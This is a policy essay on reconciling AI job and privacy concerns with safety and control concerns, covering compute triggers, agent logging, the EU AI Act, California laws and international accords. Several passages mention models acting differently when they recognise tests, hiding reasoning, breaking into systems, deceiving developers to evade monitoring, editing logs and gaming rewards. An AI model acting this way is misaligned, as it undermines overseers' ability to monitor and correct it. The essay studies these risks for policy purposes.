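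The council wrote only about the near to medium term. If that means ten years, the period ended in October 2026, and the council could have been right about it without giving any guidance on the next ten. The claim is doubtful even for the first ten years, because an inspectorate that takes five years to build would be ready now only if a government had started it in 2021, when human-level AI still seemed remote to most people.

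Another premise was that work on present risks is the best preparation for later ones. The council wanted agencies to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems they could already see while funding research on longer-term ones. Later events have supported this premise better, especially for security. Anthropic has dealt with more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its own systems, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Such repairs can make both customers' conversations and the model harder to steal.

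An official who has spent ten years enforcing data-protection law knows how to inspect a company, but not how to tell whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In the consultation before the report, Stephen Smith of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence wrote that losing control of AI is "no different from loss of control of other autonomous or semi-autonomous systems". That describes Anthropic's misconfigured test network fairly well. It fits less well when a model can leave things out of its written reasoning on request, which an automated crane cannot do.

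The council's expectations about work have also held up poorly. White House economists had predicted that automation would hurt lower-wage jobs most, and the council proposed retraining people for occupations that complement AI. But the clearest signs of trouble in 2026 are among young people in occupations that employ many graduates. Retraining of this kind also helps only while complementary occupations exist. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, written six weeks after the council's report came out, Hibbard (2016) mocked the report's comparison of AI with mobile computing and suspected officials of understating AI's effects to avoid alarming the public.

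### Two proposals for cooperation

The two camps may be able to share parts of a policy even if they can't share a whole one. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, calls them "presentists" and "futurists" and thinks they are arguing about the wrong thing. Baum traces part of the futurist view to a belief in equality. If every life counts the same, so do the lives of people not yet born. The same belief makes people object to racially biased software, but futurists may neglect that problem because its effects might not last.

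Baum proposed a different division, between "intellectualists", who develop AI for its own sake, and "societalists", who develop it for the good of society. Many presentists and futurists would be societalists. They could encourage more AI researchers to care about the effects of their work, a habit that might persist as today's long-term AI becomes near-term, and they could work on technical problems that matter to both groups. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper, drew praise from both because problems such as harmful side effects can occur in a cleaning robot as well as in a far more capable system.

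Baum's best point about policy is that rules for present AI give governments a reason to hire people who understand the technology, and those people will still be there when the technology changes. Baum also suggests keeping rules general so that they don't go out of date. This is weaker, because a company could claim to have followed a rule like "choose the AI design that is more beneficial to society" whatever it built. The new division also leaves the old dispute largely unresolved, since two societalists can disagree about every one of the forty posts. Baum accepts this and considers it ordinary politics.

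Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, propose an approach that requires less common ground. It relies on "incompletely theorized agreements", a term from constitutional law for cases where people agree on a decision without agreeing on the reasons for it. For example, if one neighbour wants a lower speed limit to protect children and another wants it to reduce noise, the town can pass it without deciding who is right. Stix and Maas recommend such agreements when a disagreement looks intractable and a practical problem is urgent, and cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example of what the method can achieve.

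The example closest to privacy is a rule against opaque systems that shape what people see and believe. Some people would support it because companies profit from watching their customers, and others because they worry that one generation could use such systems to make its own values permanent.

Stix and Maas argue that unity helps researchers influence policy. They describe scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s, kept to a few concrete goals and contributed to the 1972 treaty. Nanotechnology researchers argued bitterly in public in 2003 and missed a chance to influence policy. These cases are suggestive, but the treaty also required both superpowers to want it, and a few selected examples can't show how much the scientists' unity contributed.

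Stix and Maas acknowledge that an agreement without shared reasons is brittle, because nobody knows which later question will break it. It may also end a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. The worst outcome is agreement on a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which conceals the dispute and commits nobody to anything. They therefore advise limiting agreements to specific measures, such as a certification scheme with named tests.

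### What happens when money is short

Budget decisions are among the most likely to break such an agreement. The two neighbours can both vote for the speed limit, but if the town can afford only one camera, they will disagree over whether to put it by the school or on the noisy bend. An AI office that receives 1,000 incident reports a year and can investigate only 100 has the same problem. To decide which reports to investigate first, its managers need the reasons that the agreement left out.

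A measure can also help both camps and still not be worth funding. For example, an office might have enough free posts to staff only one programme. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each camp values its own favourite at 10, the other camp's favourite at 1 and a shared programme at 6. Tossing a coin between the two favourites would give each camp 5.5 on average, so both should prefer the shared programme. If they valued the shared programme at only 5, both would do better with the coin toss.

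People can support AI safety work in principle while favouring almost any level of resources for it. Amodei has called for slowing the development of frontier AI, but Anthropic devoted 6% of its research and development computing to safety work in one week of July 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Supporters of safety work could consider that share far too low or about right.

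The objection limits what these agreements can do, but they can still be useful. Legislators often agree on a split without agreeing on the reasons for it. They could, for example, reserve half the investigations for each kind of harm. That bargain would probably last until one side became convinced that its problem had grown.

### Measures that help with both, and measures that help with one

Shared measures save mainly on fixed costs. If it takes ten officials to obtain and defend a legal right to enter companies and read their records, and five more to investigate each set of concerns, a joint inspectorate needs 20 people instead of the 30 that two separate ones would need.

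**Incident reporting** requires companies to tell an authority about serious failures. Companies can use the same form to report a leak of medical records or an agent that broke into another company's network, recording which model was involved, what access it had, what went wrong and who was affected. Other companies can then check for the same fault. UA.News reports that Amodei wants a law requiring public reporting of serious incidents. But this measure does little for jobs, because an employer that stops advertising trainee posts has no incident to report.

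**Outside auditors** with access to a company's internal systems can check whether it deletes the data it promised to delete and whether its monitors watch the agents they are supposed to watch. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Amodei would make such evaluators compulsory, with bank supervision as a possible model, according to Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026). His proposed audits concentrate on biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security, so the teams would need to add a privacy specialist, who could use the same right of access.

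Whistleblower protection bars companies from punishing employees who report wrongdoing. It is valuable because employees notice problems that forms and audits don't cover, and it costs little because the government doesn't have to search for the wrongdoing itself. A general law would protect both an engineer who reports that managers ignored a failed safety test and a clerk who reports that they sold personal data. If the law covered only warnings of catastrophe, the clerk could still be fired for reporting.

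Other measures address mainly one problem. Retraining can help a displaced bookkeeper find work, but it doesn't affect whether people can switch off an AI system. A right to have personal data deleted reduces what a thief can steal or a company can infer. Specialists test for dangerous abilities by giving a model tasks such as breaking into a dummy network. These tests show what the model could do in the wrong hands or on its own. They don't measure effects on wages, though a hacking test is somewhat relevant to the safety of personal data.

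A government that funded only shared measures would have inspectors and protected whistleblowers, but no retraining courses for bookkeepers who lose their jobs and no staff to test whether AI systems can hack. These measures would protect privacy fairly well but do little for jobs, because most of them address failures inside companies, and an employer can replace its staff with AI without any such failure.

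### Logging what AI agents do at work

Some measures help one cause at the expense of the other. One example is a rule requiring employers to log everything their AI agents do. There are strong arguments both for and against such a rule.

An AI agent in an accounts department might email the bank details of 4,000 customers to an outside address because a clerk asked it to, because a criminal hid an instruction in an email it read, or because it misunderstood a harmless request. Each cause calls for a different remedy. An investigator could tell them apart with a full log of the clerk's request, the files the agent opened, what it wrote while working through the task, and whose permissions it used.

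Investigators can't decide in advance which records to keep. Infobae reports that Anthropic examined more than a billion decisions by its internal agents, and that its monitors had blocked about one in 47,000. If Anthropic had kept records of only those roughly 21,000 blocked decisions, it might have lost the record of a serious failure that the monitors missed. Anthropic didn't find its January 2026 incident until August, and might never have found it if it had deleted its records after 90 days.

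But the log also records the clerk's working life. It might show that the clerk asked the agent to move a hospital appointment, soften a message to a union representative, and explain the tax rules for the third time that month. Before the office had agents, the clerk would have handled much of this in a phone call or a private conversation with a colleague. A manager who can search the log can monitor the clerk without any other surveillance software.

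Deletion rights sharpen the conflict, because if the clerk can have those records erased, the evidence of what the agent did may be lost too. A company can replace names with codes, but an investigator eventually has to know whose permissions the agent used. The company could also keep only a list of actions and discard the text, which would often be enough to show that files had left the company. But Anthropic couldn't have recognised from such a list that its models were at fault as well as the test set-up.

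The same limits on access to a log can serve both privacy and control. A complete log attracts thieves, and an agent that could edit it could hide its own mistakes. Both are reasons to keep the log in a separate store that managers can't search, that two authorised people must open together, and that records every search. A law could also forbid employers to use the contents in appraisals or dismissals, except for serious misconduct.

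Safety and privacy still conflict over how long a company should keep the full record of what an AI agent does. A reasonable compromise is to base the period on what the agent can do. The company could keep the record for a year or more if the agent can move money or change software, and for a few weeks if it only books meeting rooms.

Having a model read the logs first reduces human snooping but doesn't end it. Anthropic's after-the-fact monitor flags one or two cases in every 1,000. At that rate, if an office's agents took 10,000 actions a day, someone would have to read 10 to 20 extracts daily, and most would probably be innocent.

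### Open weights, restriction and resilience

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Publishing the weights can help protect privacy because a clinic, for example, can run the model on its own machines without sending patients' records to an AI company. It can also ease the economic worry that a few companies will own the tools everyone works with. But it seriously weakens control, because the developer can't monitor, repair or recall the copies, and users can remove the safety training.

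Stix and Maas listed norms for publishing AI research as a promising subject for agreement, since people worried about criminals and people worried about advanced AI might both want more caution. Agreement on openness is harder, because many people who worry about privacy and concentrated power want less restriction. A licence would resolve part of this conflict by letting the clinic run the model locally without the file being published, which would protect its patients just as well. But small firms and outside researchers would still depend on the developer's permission, and each licensed copy would be another one that could be stolen.

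The wider disagreement is between restriction, which keeps powerful AI under the control of a few, and resilience, which makes society better able to absorb failures and attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that restrictions become harder to enforce as the technology gets cheaper, and that relying on a few suppliers creates single points of failure.

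Resilience usually serves both sets of concerns, except in the case of a permanent loss of control. If a bank calls customers back on a known number before making a large transfer, it defeats a cloned voice whether a criminal or an AI agent is behind the call. Restriction more often helps with one set of concerns and worsens the other. Inspectors can watch five companies much more easily than a million computers, but limiting AI to those five would give them control of the systems that replace other firms' workers.

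A temporary restriction can give people time to build defences. If banks need four months to replace identity checks that rely on a customer's voice, there is a good case for holding back a perfect voice-cloning model for four months, but not for ten years. The delay helps only if the banks use it to replace those checks. Portfolio reports that Amodei has proposed a delay with a different purpose, in which companies would wait before using a much more capable model to develop AI further. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a regulator could extend it considerably.

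### Rules with triggers, review dates and expiry dates

People who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive can still agree on a rule that takes effect only when a measurable condition, called a trigger, is met. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2027 can support the rule because they expect it to apply soon, and someone who expects it in 2060 can support it because they expect it to impose no burden for decades. This is an incompletely theorized agreement in which the parties disagree about facts instead of values. It addresses the evidence dilemma by specifying in advance what evidence will bring the rule into force.

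President Barack Obama suggested something like this in 2016. MIRI recounts that he thought it prudent to look for benchmarks that would show general intelligence "developing on the horizon", and he expected that later generations would see it coming. When the White House asked researchers for such milestones, one answer was a robot that does the full range of housework as well as a person, and another was a single method that works across many kinds of task. A law triggered by the housework robot would probably still not be in force after an AI system had proved the Riemann hypothesis, while one triggered by the general method might have come into force years ago, when language models were much weaker.

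Triggers can protect workers too. American states already pay extra weeks of unemployment benefit when unemployment passes a set level. That trigger could miss the harm that economists suspect AI is causing now, because young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI has fallen behind their employment in other occupations without a spike in graduate unemployment. A better trigger might track the gap between the two groups of occupations.

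A review date requires officials to reconsider a rule by a certain day, which gives them a chance to replace a trigger that has stopped working. An expiry date ends the rule unless legislators renew it. Expiry suits a rule that would do more harm by outliving its purpose than by lapsing, such as a detailed technical standard for one type of model. It is a bad choice for a safeguard against permanent harm, because a deadlocked legislature could let the safeguard lapse before it was needed. A review date is safer for such a safeguard because the rule stays in force until legislators vote to change it.

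### How triggers fail

The best-known trigger for rules on frontier AI is the amount of computation used in training. Some laws and regulations set the threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Companies have to plan and pay for computation, so they can estimate it before training starts, and models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using it as a first filter to pick out models for notification and testing, on the expectation that regulators will update the threshold and combine it with other measures.

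A fixed threshold catches more and more models as computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI, a research group, concludes that regulators must either cope with large numbers of models or keep raising the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimated in April 2025 that 103 to 306 models would pass 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. If an office of forty people worked only on these models, each person would have about three to eight of them.

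A threshold can also miss the models it was meant to cover. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Many had used far fewer, and some of the models below the threshold had advanced the frontier. Better algorithms had produced much of the improvement that regulators expected to come from extra computation.

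*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the figure includes the later stages of training, so a company can't explain it away by counting only the first stage. A commenter points out that "most" leaves open the possibility that Anthropic's largest models passed the threshold. A law with a threshold of 10^26 might therefore cover the strongest Claude models but miss others nearly as strong, while covering a competitor's weaker model whose training wasted computation.

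Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that the company has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June. McCandlish thinks this lower threshold would affect Anthropic more than most developers because it trains more efficiently, though the company can't see its competitors' figures. It is better for now, but if algorithms became three times as efficient every year (an invented rate), about two years of progress would cancel out the tenfold cut. Officials would also have to examine many more models under the lower threshold.

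OpenAI favours a measure closer to ability. Its *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes pretraining loss as one basis for shared safety standards. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. The original ChatGPT's model scored about 0.99 on the company's main test and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. Strong abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared once losses fell below 0.8.

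Kaplan welcomed the data but objected that loss does not reflect the next stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for completing tasks well. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports figures for older OpenAI models that show how much this omission matters. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
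|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. It could also have made models less safe, because a company that can't lower its loss further may rely more on reinforcement learning, and badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximize a score at the expense of what people wanted. Kaplan cites Goodhart's law here, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it.

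Kaplan would combine several measures as triggers, including tests of finished models, direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Each can fail. For instance, a model may behave better than usual when it recognises a test. Combining triggers works best when they fail independently. If each of three independent triggers misses a dangerous model 30% of the time, all three will miss it less than 3% of the time. But if each also has a 10% chance of going off for a harmless model, at least one will give a false alarm 27% of the time.

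Whether that is acceptable depends on what the trigger leads to. A needless inspection takes some staff time, so a 27% rate may be tolerable. A needless halt to training could cost far more. Under Amodei's proposal, as Portfolio describes it, a regulator could stop training or deployment above certain levels of capability if the company lacked adequate safety assurances, even without an apparent immediate danger. A regulator with that power should make a second, more careful assessment after the trigger goes off.

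Someone also has to check the figures for training computation, which McCandlish acknowledged laboratories usually keep secret for competitive reasons. Outsiders overestimated Anthropic's figures until the company chose to publish them, and a regulator without auditors inside the company could have made the same mistake.

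## How laws and agreements divide their attention

By December 2026 governments had turned many of these ideas into laws, bills and international declarations. These can be compared by what they require on jobs and privacy, what they require on safety and control, whether they are binding, and whether they have taken effect. Several laws that politicians announced in 2026 don't apply until 2027 or later.

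### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates both particular uses of AI and the most capable general models. On its *AI Act* page, the European Commission calls the law the first-ever legal framework on AI.

One part of the Act sorts uses by risk. It bans a few, including software that infers employees' emotions at work for anything other than medical or safety reasons. It classes others as "high-risk", including software that screens job applicants, assigns tasks according to people's behaviour, or helps decide whom to promote or dismiss. Developers of high-risk systems have to look for risks, use suitable data, build in logging and make human oversight possible. Employers have to tell workers before using such a system on them. An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers most questions about personal data. The Act can help an applicant whom software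 treats unfairly, but it does not stop an employer from replacing staff with AI.

The other part covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Their developers have had to document them since August 2025. Under the Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must also test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Act's code of practice lists loss of control among those risks. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who break these rules and to have their models withdrawn from the European market.

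The EU postponed its high-risk rules, which were due to start on the same day. Pala (2026), in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*, reports that under amendments adopted on 29 June, the rules will apply to stand-alone systems such as hiring software from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into products from 2 August 2028. So in December 2026 the Act's duties on frontier models are in force, but not most of its duties on hiring software.

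The delay arose because industry and member states doubted that companies and regulators would be ready, and Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains that the extra time is meant to let technical standards catch up. These reasons differ from the crowding-out that critics of superintelligence talk have warned about, though the result looks similar. The same amendments added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, with a deadline of 2 December 2026, which suggests that lawmakers had not lost interest in present harms.

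The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and hoped the amendments would fix this. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly postpone the Act's duties. If that is right, the argument over those duties will return in 2027, and the EU may postpone them again. Meanwhile, a rejected applicant can still rely on the GDPR and ordinary discrimination law.

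Job and privacy concerns can also conflict. To find out whether hiring software rejects too many people from an ethnic minority, a developer needs to know the applicants' ethnicity, which is highly sensitive data. One amendment to the Act allows developers to process such data to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary.

### California's veto and the laws that followed

California has passed separate laws for different AI problems. Its first attempt at a law on catastrophic risk, Senate Bill 1047, would have required developers of the largest models and the companies that supplied their computing power to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. It would also have set up a state Board of Frontier Models. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

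Newsom (2024) gave three main reasons for the veto in *SB 1047 Veto Message*. The bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, so it could give the public "a false sense of security". It also ignored whether a model would be used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and so would have applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. Finally, it lacked an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. Newsom agreed that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and had signed over a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the previous 30 days.

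The objection about size has held up fairly well, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less computation than the 10^26 operations common in such laws. That is a reason to choose a better trigger or cover more models, but a weak reason to have no law. The objection about context has held up less well. Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during the company's own security exercises, before any customer had put them to a sensitive use. A law that applied only to where companies deploy AI would not have covered any of the four incidents.

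Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States and less strict than SB 1047. It took effect on 1 January 2026. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main duties for developers:

- publish a framework for managing severe risks
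- publish a report before releasing a new frontier model
- send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services
- report critical safety incidents to the same office.

The law also protects whistleblowers and, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), creates civil penalties. The assessments cover risks from a company's internal use of its models, which matters because a developer may use a model for months before selling it.

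SB 53 still relies on a threshold of 10^26 operations, so Newsom's complaint about size applies to the law he signed. It also defines incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, although a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring can count without injuring anyone. The break-ins during Anthropic's exercises caused no known injuries, and the company found no concealment, so SB 53 might not have required it to report any of them.

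SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit either. Two laws from September 2026 create standards for auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent audits, and Assembly Bill (AB) 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with rules on their independence. These laws should make it easier to find a trustworthy auditor, but a frontier developer can still go without one.

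### California's rules on work and privacy

Newsom also signed several laws on AI at work in September 2026. The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) describes them as the first of their kind in the country. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains three of them in detail.

**SB 947**, the "No Robo Bosses Act", applies from July 2027. An employer that relies primarily on software to discipline or dismiss someone must first have a person check the software's output against other information, such as personnel records or witness interviews. The employer must also tell the employee about the software, and the employee can ask for a description of the personal data it used. An employer may escape most of these duties by claiming that the software was only one factor among several,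 which an employee would find hard to disprove.

AB 1883 bans AI surveillance tools that infer an employee's emotional state or collect data from their nervous system. The ban on inferring emotions applies regardless of how the employer obtained the information used. The law takes effect in January 2027 and has a safety exception whose scope is still unclear.

**SB 951** also starts in January 2027. California employers already have to give notice of mass layoffs. If AI or other automation wholly or substantially caused the layoffs, the notice will have to identify the technology, the number of workers affected and the tasks it is taking over. The state will publish summaries, which should help economists who have so far had to guess which workers lost their jobs to AI. But the notices won't cover firms that simply hire fewer beginners.

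California already had a general privacy law that lets residents have a business delete data it collected from them. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that SB 923 extends this right to data the business collected about them from other sources. Another law requires data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, to check the state's system for deletion requests every 30 days instead of every 45. These rules limit what an AI system can learn about someone, but they don't control the system itself.

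In California, cost to industry seems to have been a bigger obstacle to both AI safety bills and worker protection bills than rivalry between the two causes. Governor Newsom vetoed a strong safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed a weaker one in 2025. In 2025 he also vetoed an earlier No Robo Bosses Act, which would have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, and in 2026 he signed a narrower version, SB 947. Business groups led the opposition to SB 947, objecting to vague definitions and compliance problems, and Newsom wrote in his letter on SB 1047 that he was worried about curtailing innovation.

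### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of protection that each company is supposed to have: internal controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives reports from the team and the auditor. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems. The accord has no provisions on jobs or privacy.

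The AI accord signed by Trump and industry leaders is voluntary. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by a former official of the committee that screens foreign investment in the United States, applies that committee's test for agreements with companies, which must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. The former official argues that the accord fails because it mostly sets out what the companies "believe" they "should" do, and companies can't violate a statement of belief. This is slightly too harsh on the wording. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a later sentence in which the companies say they "are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it, though there is no penalty for breaking that commitment.

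The accord became easier to check on 3 December, when members of the administration's AI task force met the companies. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that by 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put internal controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and by then the companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet to review compliance. Outsiders will be able to find out whether a company has hired an auditor, but they will find it much harder to tell whether the auditor saw anything important.

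Endorsing auditors is a considerable shift from the Trump administration's earlier position, but a smaller one from the policy of 2023. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that administration officials had been suspicious of the most likely outside evaluators, and that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". In 2023, the Biden administration had obtained more detailed voluntary commitments and then issued an executive order with binding parts, which Trump later revoked. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) recounts that in June 2026 the president created a new but voluntary review of frontier models before release.

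### Bills before Congress

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has rules in place, and require federal approval before companies deploy advanced systems. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors' summary lists no provisions on wages, retraining or personal data.

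The sponsors seem to have had trouble defining superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, proposed banning AI that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks. That would have banned human-level AI, and perhaps some models already on sale, since they match people at translation, programming and mathematics. A later press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead describes AI that exceeds human performance in most domains. This wording leaves human-level AI legal once the pause ends, but someone still has to decide what counts as a domain and how many make "most". Both versions also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity. Nobody can safely test for that capability directly, so regulators would have to infer it from tests of narrower abilities.

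Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. The midterm elections improved its chances. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, count at least 259 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the next Senate. But even if every Democrat supported the ban, which is unlikely, the sponsors would still need Republican votes to end a filibuster, which takes 60 senators, or to override a presidential veto, which takes 67 senators and about 290 representatives.

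The FRONTIER Act has better prospects. It began as part of a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. The draft would have required large developers to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors. The auditors would have had full access to a company's records and staff, and would have checked every six months whether it was following its plans. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft included fines of up to $1 million per violation per day and provided $300 million over three years for the federal office in charge. In exchange, it would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI.

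Federal proposals offer less on jobs and privacy than on safety and control. The draft's main provision on jobs was research to track AI's effects on them, which would inform officials but not retrain workers. Congress has passed privacy laws for particular kinds of information, such as medical records, but never a general one, so protection still varies from state to state. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the draft would have left generally applicable state privacy laws in place. The most detailed federal proposals of 2026 concentrated on safety and control, but none had become law by early December.

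### Paris and Bridgetown

The original signatories of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, an international declaration of 9 November 2026, were the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway; ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI; and four civil-society organisations (Haber, *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi*, 2026). Neither the United States nor China was among them, though the US Treasury secretary took part in the meeting.

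The commitments in the French announcement are more specific than the accord's. Developers promised to publish their models' known risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate the models, and create ways to interrupt them, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale damage. The evaluations will focus particularly on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. But Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the announcement set no timetable or sanctions.

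Two weeks later UN Secretary-General António Guterres made another appeal, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados. Reports differ on how much he asked for. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* says that countries should establish a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, by next year. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* quotes him as calling on them only to "begin discussions" on one. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) adds that the summit aimed for comparable assessments, common terminology and shared lessons from serious incidents, without assuming that one model would suit every country. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to pursue the framework.

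The UN scientists' preliminary report in July named discrimination and privacy violations as well as superintelligence that people might struggle to control, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026).

| Instrument | Jobs and privacy | Safety and control | Binding? | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: uses | Ban on inferring emotions at work; duties for hiring and management software | Logging and human oversight of high-risk systems | Yes | Bans are; high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
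| EU AI Act: general models | Little | Tests, risk reduction and incident reports for the largest models | Yes | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | None | Published safety plans, risk assessments, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes, since January 2026 |
| California's 2026 employment laws | Human checks on dismissals, limits on surveillance, notices of layoffs due to AI | None | Yes | No; they start in January and July 2027 |
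| California's general privacy law | Rights over personal data, including deletion | None | Yes | Yes |
| White House accord | None | Internal controls, outside auditors, board oversight | No | Signed, with first deadlines on 31 December |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | None in the sponsors' summary | Ban on superintelligence, pause on advanced AI, federal approval | It would be | No; it is a bill |
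| FRONTIER Act | None for workers | Safety plans, incident reports, outside review | It would be | No; it is a bill |
| Paris Call | None | Evaluations, incident alerts, ways to interrupt models | No | Signed, with no timetable |
| UN appeal | None specific | Talks on a framework with independent oversight | No | No |

### Why a single policy is hard to write

The AI Act comes closest to a single policy, but it still divides the work among different authorities. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* reports that the central AI Office will supervise some systems built on general-purpose models, if the same company makes both the model and the system. National authorities remain responsible in areas such as policing, border control, the courts and banking. This division makes sense because the work calls for different specialists.

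Dividing oversight among offices can also leave nobody able to see the whole problem. Suppose an AI agent that runs a Californian company's payroll breaks into a supplier's network, copies its staff records and recommends dismissing three people on the basis of false information. The Office of Emergency Services might handle the break-in, a privacy regulator would handle the copied records, and from July 2027 labour officials would handle the dismissals. Each office could close its case without learning that one faulty agent caused all three problems. A shared register of incidents would help, even if the offices stayed separate.

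Congress has the same difficulty before any law exists. Saxena reports that the Obernolte–Trahan draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees if filed as one bill, so the sponsors split it into 11. By September, the bills assigned to the science committee had cleared it, but none had reached the House floor. A special committee on AI would be one solution, but Lau and colleagues note that some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdictions, which gives them a reason to oppose a single policy whatever they think of superintelligence.

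**Standards of evidence** also differ. Under SB 947, a reviewer examines a decision about one employee, using records and perhaps witnesses, while under SB 53 a company estimates the chance of a disaster that has never happened. Legislators will rarely act in time to prevent such a disaster if they require the kind of evidence used in an employee's case, but if they accept forecasts as grounds for punishing employers, they will punish some who have done nothing wrong. In his veto letter, Newsom asked for both early action and empirical evidence. Tests of what models can do are probably the best way to satisfy both demands, because they provide evidence of a danger before it harms anyone, though they can't show how often it will occur.

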